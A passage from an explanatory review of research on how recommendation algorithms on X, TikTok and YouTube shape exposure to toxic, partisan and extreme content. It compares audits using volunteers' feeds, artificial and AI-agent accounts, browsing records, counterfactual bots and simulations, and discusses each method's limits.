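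In a second, preregistered study, Epstein and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties are therefore fairly well supported. The result for Republicans is close to zero in both studies. Participants in both parties thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

The gap could exist even if X treated Democrats and Republicans the same way. The researchers seem to have compared everyone with the same estimates of which values X favours. If so, a gap would appear whenever Democrats gave more weight than Republicans to values, such as caring, that X disfavours for everyone.

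*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to promote. The order of posts in the resulting feeds had no correlation with their order in the engagement-based feeds. This is evidence that engagement-based ranking doesn't sort posts by the values people choose, but not that it works against those values, since sorting posts alphabetically would probably give a correlation near zero too. Epstein warned in an interview that feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers, and Milli and colleagues had the same concern about feeds ranked by stated preferences.

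### The role of replies

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause much of the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what matches their values, but they also reply to posts they want to argue with. A system that treats every reply as a sign of interest will show them more such posts, and they may reply to those as well.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but they can count for much more in the ranking. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, so if 7 of every 100 interactions were replies and the other 93 were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the weighted total.

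The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 people, so the 6.8% amounts to about 65 replies, split between two parties. They did not test whether replying to a post changes what a user sees next, and they call for an experiment that would. Democrats may also see more posts that clash with their values because X has more right-leaning content. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts in the study show the opposite, and only the replies support the claim at all.

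X has since changed how it treats replies. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced what he called a small tweak to make people's posts more visible to mutual followers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). After Epstein and colleagues published their study in August, Bier, who had since left the job, responded that its description of the system was out of date. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, posts that provoke people into reacting. He said X had therefore given that prediction a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

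With such a boost, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply gets as much credit for replies as a stranger's post with a 15% chance. The stranger's post still gains as much from angry replies as before, but more friends' posts now rank above it.

Bier's statement supports the idea that angry replies were pushing provocative posts up the feed, since X could see its own data, but he gave no figures that would let outsiders check the size of the reduction. One user counted the accounts in his own ranked feed, and *twitter thoughts for you* reports that people he followed accounted for 37% of the first 300 items after the change, up from 27% before. That is consistent with a boost for friends, but it doesn't show whether ragebait declined.

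### What two feeds can't separate

Milli and colleagues compared only the first ten tweets from each feed, whereas people view about 30 in an average session. The results were similar with the first five, so the exact cut-off may not matter much, but they could differ for the rest of the session. Participants also had to rate every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

Both studies relied on volunteers willing to install software in a desktop browser. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Quotas like those Epstein and colleagues used can correct the mix of ages or parties, but they cannot correct for differences between people who accept such software and people who refuse it, or between feeds on computers and on phones. Some researchers have software agents browse both feeds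 instead of recruiting people.

A larger difficulty is that the ranked feed draws on a different pool of posts, because it includes accounts the user does not follow. In the 2023 data, these made up more than half of the accounts in users' ranked feeds. Suppose 8% of posts in the chronological feed are hostile, compared with 12% in the ranked feed. If ranking only the posts from followed accounts would give 9%, then one percentage point of the difference comes from ranking those posts and three come from adding strangers' posts. Milli and colleagues measured the two effects together. Epstein and colleagues avoided combining them by studying only posts from followed accounts, but their results leave out whatever strangers' posts add.

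Gauthier and colleagues found on X that earlier ranking can also shape the chronological feed. If ranking had led people to follow angrier accounts before February 2023, their chronological feeds were already angrier as a result, and the comparison by Milli and colleagues understates the full effect of ranking on anger.

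## Audits with artificial accounts on X and TikTok

Researchers who use artificial accounts can decide each account's whole history, because software does all the following, watching and liking. When they collect volunteers' feeds instead, they have to accept whatever the volunteers did on the platform beforehand. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) calls using artificial accounts the most popular way to audit a platform, since it gives researchers the most control over the variables and avoids the cost of recruiting people.

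### How an audit runs

Most audits of this kind follow roughly the same steps.

1. The researchers register new accounts, each with its own name, email address and apparent location.
2. They give each account a history. A program might follow certain politicians, for example, or watch several hundred videos from one party's supporters.
3. They vary one attribute, such as the declared age, and keep everything else the same.
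4. The program opens the feed at set times and records the posts.
5. Software, now often a language model, classifies the posts, and people check a sample of the labels.
6. The researchers compare the mix of posts between accounts, or with a baseline.

The third step is hard to carry out with real people. Let s stand for what the platform can see about an account, such as its age, and let π stand for the rule by which the account reacts to posts. If Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, the effect of changing s from 25 years old to 55 is:

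effect = average Y (55, π) − average Y (25, π)

A real 25-year-old and a real 55-year-old differ in what they like as well as in age, so both π and s differ, and either could cause a difference between their feeds. Two artificial accounts can differ in s but have the same π.

### AI agents on X

Earlier artificial accounts mostly followed simple scripts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether each account would like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The model responded in character as one of 14 personas, which the researchers wrote by combining demographic traits from census data with political types defined by the Pew Research Center.

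The plan was for 80 accounts per persona, 1,120 in all, but many failed X's verification and only 826 ran. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, to 28 November, each account ran eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the ranked feed and half on the "Following" feed. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

| Type of post | Share of "Following" feed | Change in ranked feed, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
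|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

\* Not statistically significant.

In this study, polarizing posts are those that set social groups against each other in a moral conflict. The relative increase in toxic posts is large, with an interval of 14% to 70%, but it amounts to about 1.5 more toxic posts in every 100. Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in real users' feeds on X.

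Right-leaning posts gained about as much exposure with left-leaning personas as with right-leaning ones. Left-leaning personas did not receive more left-leaning posts, although they should have if X was simply giving each account more of what it liked. This looks more like a general tilt toward right-leaning posts than personalization.

The contrast for toxic posts is harder to interpret, because each ratio depends on how toxic the group's "Following" feed was. If both groups saw 5.4% toxic posts in the ranked feed, but the "Following" feeds contained 3.0% for left-leaning personas and 5.6% for right-leaning ones, the ratios would be +80% and −4%. The ratios alone therefore don't show whether X sends more toxic posts to the left-leaning personas.

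The effective sample is also smaller than 200,000 exposures, because accounts with the same persona behave almost identically. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole personas. Only eight personas leaned left and six leaned right, so the intervals for each group are rough.

Among accounts with the same persona, the researchers also varied the birth date, the gender of the display name, and the state the account connected from, all of which X could see. Averaged over all personas, these changes made little difference. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and their directions varied. X may therefore use such signals differently for different users, but the researchers treat this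 part of the study as exploratory.

### Where the "Following" feed came from

The researchers warn that the two feeds draw on different pools of posts, so their percentages, like those of Milli and colleagues, combine the effect of ranking with that of adding out-of-network posts. X had also suggested nearly every author in the chronological feeds, which served as the baseline. Before the experiment, each agent chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, and afterwards the agents chose to follow an author only 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions. If X's suggestions already favoured right-leaning accounts, the audit understates how much X as a whole favours them, as Lum and Lazovich's simulation would predict. If X suggests mostly famous and uncontroversial accounts to newcomers, the "Following" feeds were tamer than an ordinary user's, which makes the ranked feed look more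 toxic by comparison.

The agents' behavior could also have affected the results. Their instructions required them to react to at least one post in five, and they opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked about 6%. Few people read that many replies, and X's ranking system may have counted this as interest in arguments.

### Eight German parties in one feed

Audits can also use what politicians post as a baseline. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) set up two accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January 2025, a program saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour.

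The researchers also collected the posts of 436 German politicians, including those 64. If each of these posts were equally likely to appear in the ranked feed, each party's share of the politicians' posts shown there would match its share of those written.

| Party | Share of politicians' posts written | Share of politicians' posts in ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
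| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

This baseline doesn't require a second feed for comparison, but it assumes that every post should be equally likely to be seen. A party that posts a lot, as the Greens did, will look suppressed unless its posts also appear often in people's feeds.

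The measure also doesn't account for which politicians the two accounts followed. They followed 7 of the 13 BSW accounts in the study but only 8 of the 89 Green ones, and X showed posts from followed accounts more often, so even an impartial system would have over-represented BSW. This can't explain the gap between the AfD and the SPD, because the two accounts followed about one in eight of each party's politicians.

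AfD posts drew more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and engagement with them in January was about twice its level before Elon Musk endorsed the party on 20 December. Prama and colleagues used a regression to test whether engagement explained the party's visibility. Among posts with similar engagement and the same follow status, AfD posts still appeared about 1.1 times more per user than the model otherwise predicted, and BSW posts about 4 times more. The centre-right CSU had an advantage of 1.3, which would not be expected if X simply promoted extreme parties.

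The regression explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and 6% without party labels, so it left out most of what determined a post's visibility. Adjusting for likes is also problematic because the number of likes a post gets depends partly on ranking. The two accounts got nearly identical feeds, so the audit describes only one kind of user, who follows all eight parties about equally and reloads the feed every half hour, day and night.

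### Mirror-image accounts on TikTok

TikTok's For You feed has no natural chronological counterpart, so researchers have to build a comparison. They can use accounts with no history as a baseline. Yan and Wu, in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, compared the comments shown to 17 accounts trained to lean left or right with those shown to five new ones. Researchers can also train accounts in opposite directions and check whether their feeds are mirror images.

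For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 new TikTok accounts every week from late April to early November 2024, on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each week, 18 accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever the For You feed offered. The other three skipped the partisan videos. Many runs failed because TikTok detected the bot or the phone lost its connection, leaving 323 of 567 usable.

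*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's summary of its audit, reports that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side. Most of the asymmetry came from videos attacking a party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic-trained accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican-trained accounts saw.

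Even a system with no political preference could depart from the symmetry that the audit implicitly uses as its baseline. If Republican videos were more numerous or more popular, ranking by engagement would recommend more of them to everyone. The researchers therefore simulated 48 alternative feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, shares, follower counts and combinations of these. The skew in TikTok's actual recommendations was larger than in any of the simulated feeds.

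TikTok does not rank by public like counts, though, and outsiders can't see how long people watch. In an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the skew only if the parties differed on it 98 times as much as they did in likes. That makes a hidden cause less plausible, but if the gap in likes was small, a gap 98 times as large might not be enormous.

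The training was not perfectly symmetrical either. The team matched the channels by followers and likes, but the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. The training may therefore have signaled that one group of accounts liked influencers and the other liked official speeches. The accounts also stopped behaving like partisans once training ended. A Democrat might swipe past a video attacking her party, but the bots watched it, which signals interest. The researchers say they can't tell whether the skew comes from deliberate design or from how the system responds to its videos and users.

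### Cooking as a baseline

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) had each account act according to its assigned interests throughout. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to judge from each video's description and transcript whether it matched those interests. If it did, the account watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two.

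The 68 accounts had interests in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and took one side or the other. Cooking was the neutral comparison topic. In the main test, 32 accounts each watched 25 videos on their polarizing topic, waited a day and used the For You feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. They also reacted to any cooking videos that appeared.

The results differed sharply by topic. The eight accounts trained on US politics received 5,117 videos about it. Political videos made up roughly 60% to 80% of these accounts' feeds after the first day. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Cooking videos gradually came to dominate the feeds of all but the politics accounts. Another 32 accounts were trained on both cooking and a polarizing topic, and cooking videos dominated their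 feeds from the start.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They note that vaccines and US politics have similarly popular hashtags, so popularity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the accounts' script would have exaggerated any difference, because an account that sees two vaccine videos and twenty recipes, and likes them all, leads the system to show it more recipes. A person who cared about vaccines but not cooking would have given the system a different signal.

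On US politics, accounts that took one side mostly saw videos from that side. Four more accounts, run in January 2026, liked videos from both sides equally. Their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from 1 (all videos support right-wing politics) to −1 (all oppose it). This skew is the opposite of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024.

The two results are compatible. The accounts behaved differently, four accounts are very few, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may have made videos critical of the right more popular. A party in power also tends to attract more attacks. Together, the audits make it hard to claim that TikTok has a fixed political bias, though either skew could have been real when the researchers measured it.

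### Half a million observations and 67 accounts

Hazem Ibrahim, who co-led the 2024 election audit, has since argued that outsiders should make more modest claims. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested the accusation that TikTok hides one side of political disputes. They used no artificial accounts. For most of April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 real accounts every hour, collecting 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

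When they pooled the hourly records, one side of the Israel/Palestine debate seemed to get less reach, with odds against a chance result of more than 10^140 to one by the usual test. When they compared accounts instead, the difference vanished. Their effect size, Cliff's δ, comes from pairing every account on one side with every account on the other:

δ = share of pairs in which side A has more reach − share in which side B has more

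For Israel/Palestine it was 0.06, so the pro-Israel account had more reach in about 53% of pairs and the pro-Palestinian one in 47%.

The pooled test was unreliable because it treated repeated hourly records of the same video as independent evidence. The study's three topics had about 173,000 hourly records, but these held only as much information as 960 separate videos, which came from a few dozen accounts. To show the effect, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that any difference between the sides would be due to chance. The pooled test still gave a significant result 95% of the time, while the account-level test did so 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

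The sides also differed in follower count and language. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one. Because views rise more slowly than followers, large accounts look suppressed when measured by views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic.

This null result rules out very heavy suppression but not a moderate amount, because the interval for δ extends to about 0.5, at which one side would have more reach in three-quarters of pairs. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that without a platform's cooperation, an external audit "should report bounded, correlational conclusions".

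"Bounded" seems right for every audit in this section, but "correlational" is too strict for some of them. Researchers who randomly assign different birth dates to otherwise identical accounts are running an experiment, so they can say that the date caused any difference in the feeds. Ibrahim and colleagues can likewise say that watching Republican videos changed what TikTok recommended. They can't tell from their design what caused the asymmetry between the parties, so both words apply to that finding.

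### Repeating an audit three years later

An audit's findings can also become outdated. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations, the oldest more than three and a half years old. The attempt took five months and about nine person-months of work. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages, so the old code no longer ran, and advertisements and livestreams now interrupted the feed. The team also had to change parts of the original method that could have distorted the results.

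Mosnar and colleagues ran TikTok accounts in pairs. One account in each pair watched every video in the same way, while its partner differed in one respect, such as liking videos on certain topics or connecting from Germany. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. An earlier audit by Boeker and Urman found that following an author influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching mattered most, and that its influence grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once.

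That could mean TikTok had changed its system, but it could also mean TikTok had not recorded some of the accounts' actions. Follows made through the website did not seem to register at all, even for ordinary users. When the team requested their accounts' data under European privacy law, they found that TikTok may also have disregarded likes in some of the tests. An audit that did not check whether these actions were recorded could have wrongly reported that TikTok gives them little weight.

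The researchers' choices also affected the results. Mosnar and colleagues could reach completely different findings from the same data by choosing another measure of personalization, and small changes in an account's interests had similar effects. Some tests repeated soon afterwards gave the same conclusions, so the results were reliable for a particular set-up in a particular month rather than random noise. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the method as improving but still at an early stage.

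As a remedy, Mosnar and colleagues propose running the same audit continuously and on several platforms. A change in results could still come from either the system or what people were posting, but researchers could see when it happened and compare it with other platforms. Continuous audits need platforms that tolerate bots, and TikTok's stricter bot detection ended the 2024 election study in the week after the vote.

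### Control against realism

Critics object that artificial accounts show what a system can do, not what people see. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, note that auditors must make assumptions about how users behave, and that a platform may recognize the accounts and treat them differently. New accounts also get different results from older ones, even if the platform doesn't detect that they are artificial. On their first day, the AI agents on X saw 48% more polarizing posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Over the first week the figure was 33%, and it then stayed level.

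Defenders reply that full control of behaviour is worth the loss of realism, because no study of real people can hold behaviour fixed while changing one attribute. The researchers behind the AI agents say that their accounts needn't imitate people faithfully, so long as they act consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalization. If GPT-4o opens too many replies, it does so for both the 25-year-old and the 55-year-old version of a persona, so much of the error cancels when the researchers subtract one result from the other. They concede that the comparison between the two feeds lacks this protection, because the model's habits can affect the size of the amplification.

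How much the objection matters depends on the claim. What people see on average depends on two quantities:

average exposure = Σ (share of users who behave in a certain way × exposure of accounts that behave that way)

An audit with artificial accounts estimates what a platform shows to users who behave in a particular way, not what users see on average. Suppose accounts that watch only conspiracy videos get feeds with 40% conspiracy content, and all others get 1%. If one user in 200 behaves like the first group, average exposure is about 1.2%. The 40% figure is still useful, especially to a regulator concerned about that one user, but it would be a very poor estimate of what the public sees.

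Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between artificial accounts and real users by making bots more lifelike (on YouTube, some copy real viewers' histories) and by asking people whether the results match what they see. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. This fits the audit but only weakly confirms it, because people notice and remember political videos selectively. Feeds that users download and donate would better test whether the skew reached them.

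## YouTube: separating recommendations from viewers' choices

Viewers may reach extreme videos on YouTube through recommendations or by looking for them. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that recommendations lead viewers to more extreme content, such as from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a rabbit hole, in which the recommended videos grow more extreme over time. In a filter bubble, the recommended videos only resemble what the viewer has already watched.

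YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content. It later claimed that people spent 50% less time watching such videos through recommendations, and 70% less when they weren't subscribed to the channel. Outsiders can't recreate the older system to check these figures, so the date of each study's data matters.

### Comment histories and recommendation links

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out the first large test. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. Some of the channels belonged to ordinary media. The rest fell into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web", which discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views; the "Alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them; and the "Alt-right",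 which promotes them.

Outsiders can't see who watched a video, so the researchers used comments as a record of viewing. They identified people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in a given year, then checked whether those people later commented on Alt-right videos. Of those they could track from 2017, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. They also found that about 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier gone through a period of commenting only on the two milder groups.

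People sometimes comment to object, but only five of 900 comments the researchers read criticized the video. A larger problem is that the histories don't show why people moved. Recommendations could have led them to the Alt-right, or they could have found it through a guest on a show they already watched.

To study the recommendations themselves, Ribeiro and colleagues mapped which channels and videos YouTube recommended alongside others, then simulated a viewer who followed five links at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through recommended channels and about once in 2,000 through recommended videos. The researchers collected these links between May and July 2019, after YouTube's announcement, while the comments went back to 2006. The study therefore shows that people moved towards the Alt-right and that some recommendations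 led there, but not that the recommendations caused people to move.

The simulated viewer also had no watch history, a limitation that most early studies shared, according to Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022). In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues argued that such studies probably underestimate radicalization because they miss the feedback between what people watch and what YouTube offers next. Haroon's team instead trained artificial accounts, a method researchers have since used on X and TikTok. Liu and colleagues report that the team used 100,000 accounts and found that recommendations led right-leaning ones to extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way.

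Audits disagree on the direction of any bias. One, in which real users followed fixed instructions, found that recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone. Another, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots.

### How real viewers reached extreme videos

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used records of what people watched. The research company Nielsen logged the desktop browsing of 309,813 American YouTube users between January 2016 and December 2019, mostly before the announced changes. For each video from a political channel, the researchers looked up the page the viewer had visited just before.

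| Page visited just before | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site outside YouTube | 41.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| YouTube's homepage | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| A channel's page | 6.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Other | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that 36% of far-right viewing on YouTube followed another video, and concluded that recommendations could explain only a fraction of it. Counting views that began on the homepage, which also shows recommendations, raises the upper limit to about 44%. Outside links bring in almost as large a share of the audience for centrist videos as for far-right ones.

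The researchers then found that far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, which they would have if each recommendation were a little more extreme than the last. In long sessions, these videos were slightly more common near the start. People who mostly watched far-right channels on YouTube were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. Both findings suggest that viewers already had a taste for far-right content before YouTube recommended it. However, 80% of sessions contained only one video, and a change that took months would not show up within a single session.

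Browsing records also leave out the recommendations that people ignored. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues captured these with a browser extension that 1,181 Americans used between July and December 2020. They used lists from earlier researchers and monitoring groups to compile a set of "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and a more extreme set that included David Duke's.

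Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of views for alternative channels and 85% for extremist ones. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more of both types of channel.

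Chen and colleagues also gave the rabbit hole a precise definition, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
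| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Such events were a tiny part of what people watched, but they happened to 3% of participants in about five months. If that figure held for the 250 million Americans who use YouTube, it would amount to more than seven million people. Most of them presumably watched only one such video.

YouTube recommended alternative videos much more often to people who were already interested in them. On pages showing an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations were for other alternative videos, while such recommendations were very rare on pages showing mainstream news. This suggests that in 2020 YouTube was mainly recommending more alternative videos to a small audience that already watched them, rather than leading a large audience to them.

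### Counterfactual bots

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to find out what a viewer would have watched if she had left every choice to YouTube. Neither browsing records nor artificial accounts show this.

1. The researchers take a real person's record of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from Nielsen's panel.
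2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with a cleared history, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. The bots watch each video for half as long as the person did, up to ten minutes. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stop copying her and choose their next 60 videos by fixed rules. One always takes the first recommendation in the sidebar, labelled "up next". Another picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the third picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
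5. The researchers score every video by the political leaning of its channel and compare the bots.

The gap between the control and a bot that follows a rule is their estimate of what the person's own choices add:

preference = score of the person's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

A score of 0 is neutral, and higher scores are further right. The standard deviation is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. If the person's later videos average 0.20 and the up-next bot's average 0.05, her choices add 0.15. A negative result would mean YouTube's recommendations took the bot further right than she went.

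The main experiment used 125 histories from late 2021 and 2022. Of these, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers with light, medium or heavy far-right consumption. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the panel, so the researchers oversampled them. They ran the experiment in early 2023, up to three times per history, for 1,304 bot runs in total.

With centrist histories, all four bots watched similar material. With far-right histories, the three that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's, and the gap widened with the number of far-right videos in the history. For the up-next rule, every 20 additional far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. Results were similar for far-left histories, and when the bots for the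 17 heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 centrist ones, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

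This is strong evidence that in 2023 a far-right viewer who started letting YouTube choose their videos would have drifted towards the centre. Some caution is due because the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and the viewing histories came only from desktop computers.

It is less clear that the gap measures preference. The real person made her later choices with recommendations on the screen, so the control reflects both her tastes and YouTube's suggestions. The other bots reflect only the suggestions, so no bot isolates her tastes. If three of the 30 videos in each sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose one of them 10% of the time. A person who always picks a far-right video will watch only far-right videos, all of them recommended by YouTube. The whole difference would count as her preference, although she might have found few of those videos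 without the sidebar.

### The amplification paradox

Audits that follow recommendations blindly tend to find a drift towards extreme videos, but records of real viewers suggest that recommendations are not the main way viewers reach them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both can be true.

The simulated platform has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each video has a utility for each user, which is how much she would value it. Centrist videos have some value for many users, while far-right ones have value only for the few users at that end. Each user values all videos on a topic equally, and her tastes never change.

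The recommender knows nothing about politics. It sees only who has watched what, finds the ten users whose records are most similar to hers, and scores each video she has not seen:

score = Σ (similarity × watched) ÷ Σ similarity

"Watched" is 1 if the similar user has seen the video and 0 if not. For example, if three similar users have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, a video that the first two have watched scores (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.7. The system offers 20 videos at a time and the user picks one. It first learns from users who each make about 60 picks according to their tastes. The researchers then reset a user's record to a single video.

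In the first simulation, the new user picks videos at random, as an audit might. Both extremes become more common in her recommendations wherever she starts. If she starts with a far-right video, the far-right share of her recommendations rises from about 13%, close to that topic's share of all videos, to about 17% after 20 rounds.

In the second, she picks each video with a probability proportional to its utility. Ribeiro and colleagues compare her viewing with what she would have watched if she had picked from the whole catalogue in the same way. On average, users watched less of the extreme topics than in this baseline, so by their definition the system had reduced the reach of those topics.

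An invented example shows why. A centrist values a centrist video ten times as much as a far-right one, and of her 20 recommendations, 5 are far-right and 15 are centrist. She would choose a far-right video 25% of the time if she picked at random, but only 5 ÷ (5 + 150), or about 3%, of the time if she picked in proportion to how much she values each video. If a quarter of the catalogue is also far-right, 3% is her baseline, and the system has amplified nothing. But her choices make her viewing record more like those of other centrists. Once the system responds by offering only one far-right video in 20, she chooses a far-right video 1 ÷ (1 + 190), or about 0.5%, of the time, well below the baseline.

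The same logic applies to any subject with a small audience, such as Japanese carpentry, the researchers' example. It would also explain why people with extreme tastes rely on subscriptions and outside links, since recommendations give them less than they want.

Ribeiro and colleagues present the model as a kind of existence proof. They tried only one set of parameters and did not fit the model to YouTube. Two of its assumptions favour the reassuring answer. The baseline viewer picks from the whole catalogue as if she knew what every video was worth to her, whereas a real person without recommendations might never discover a niche channel. The model also fixes each simulated user's tastes, so nothing she watches can radicalize her. The model can reconcile the two kinds of study, but it can't show whether watching extreme videos makes people want more of them.

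### A vulnerable minority

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. Between 2021 and 2024, they ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 Americans on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four were on the same side of the issue as the video they had just watched, while for the others, two were.

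The slanted recommendations led conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, about the shift expected if they had picked at random. The shift among liberals was half as large. This is evidence against the idea that viewing reflects only preferences, although participants could choose from only four videos on one subject.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 among two groups in one experiment. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the two kinds of series had indistinguishable effects.

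The experiments could reliably detect only average changes of at least 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale, so they could miss large changes in a few people. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005. Sessions in the first three experiments averaged only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group, or effects that build up over months or years.

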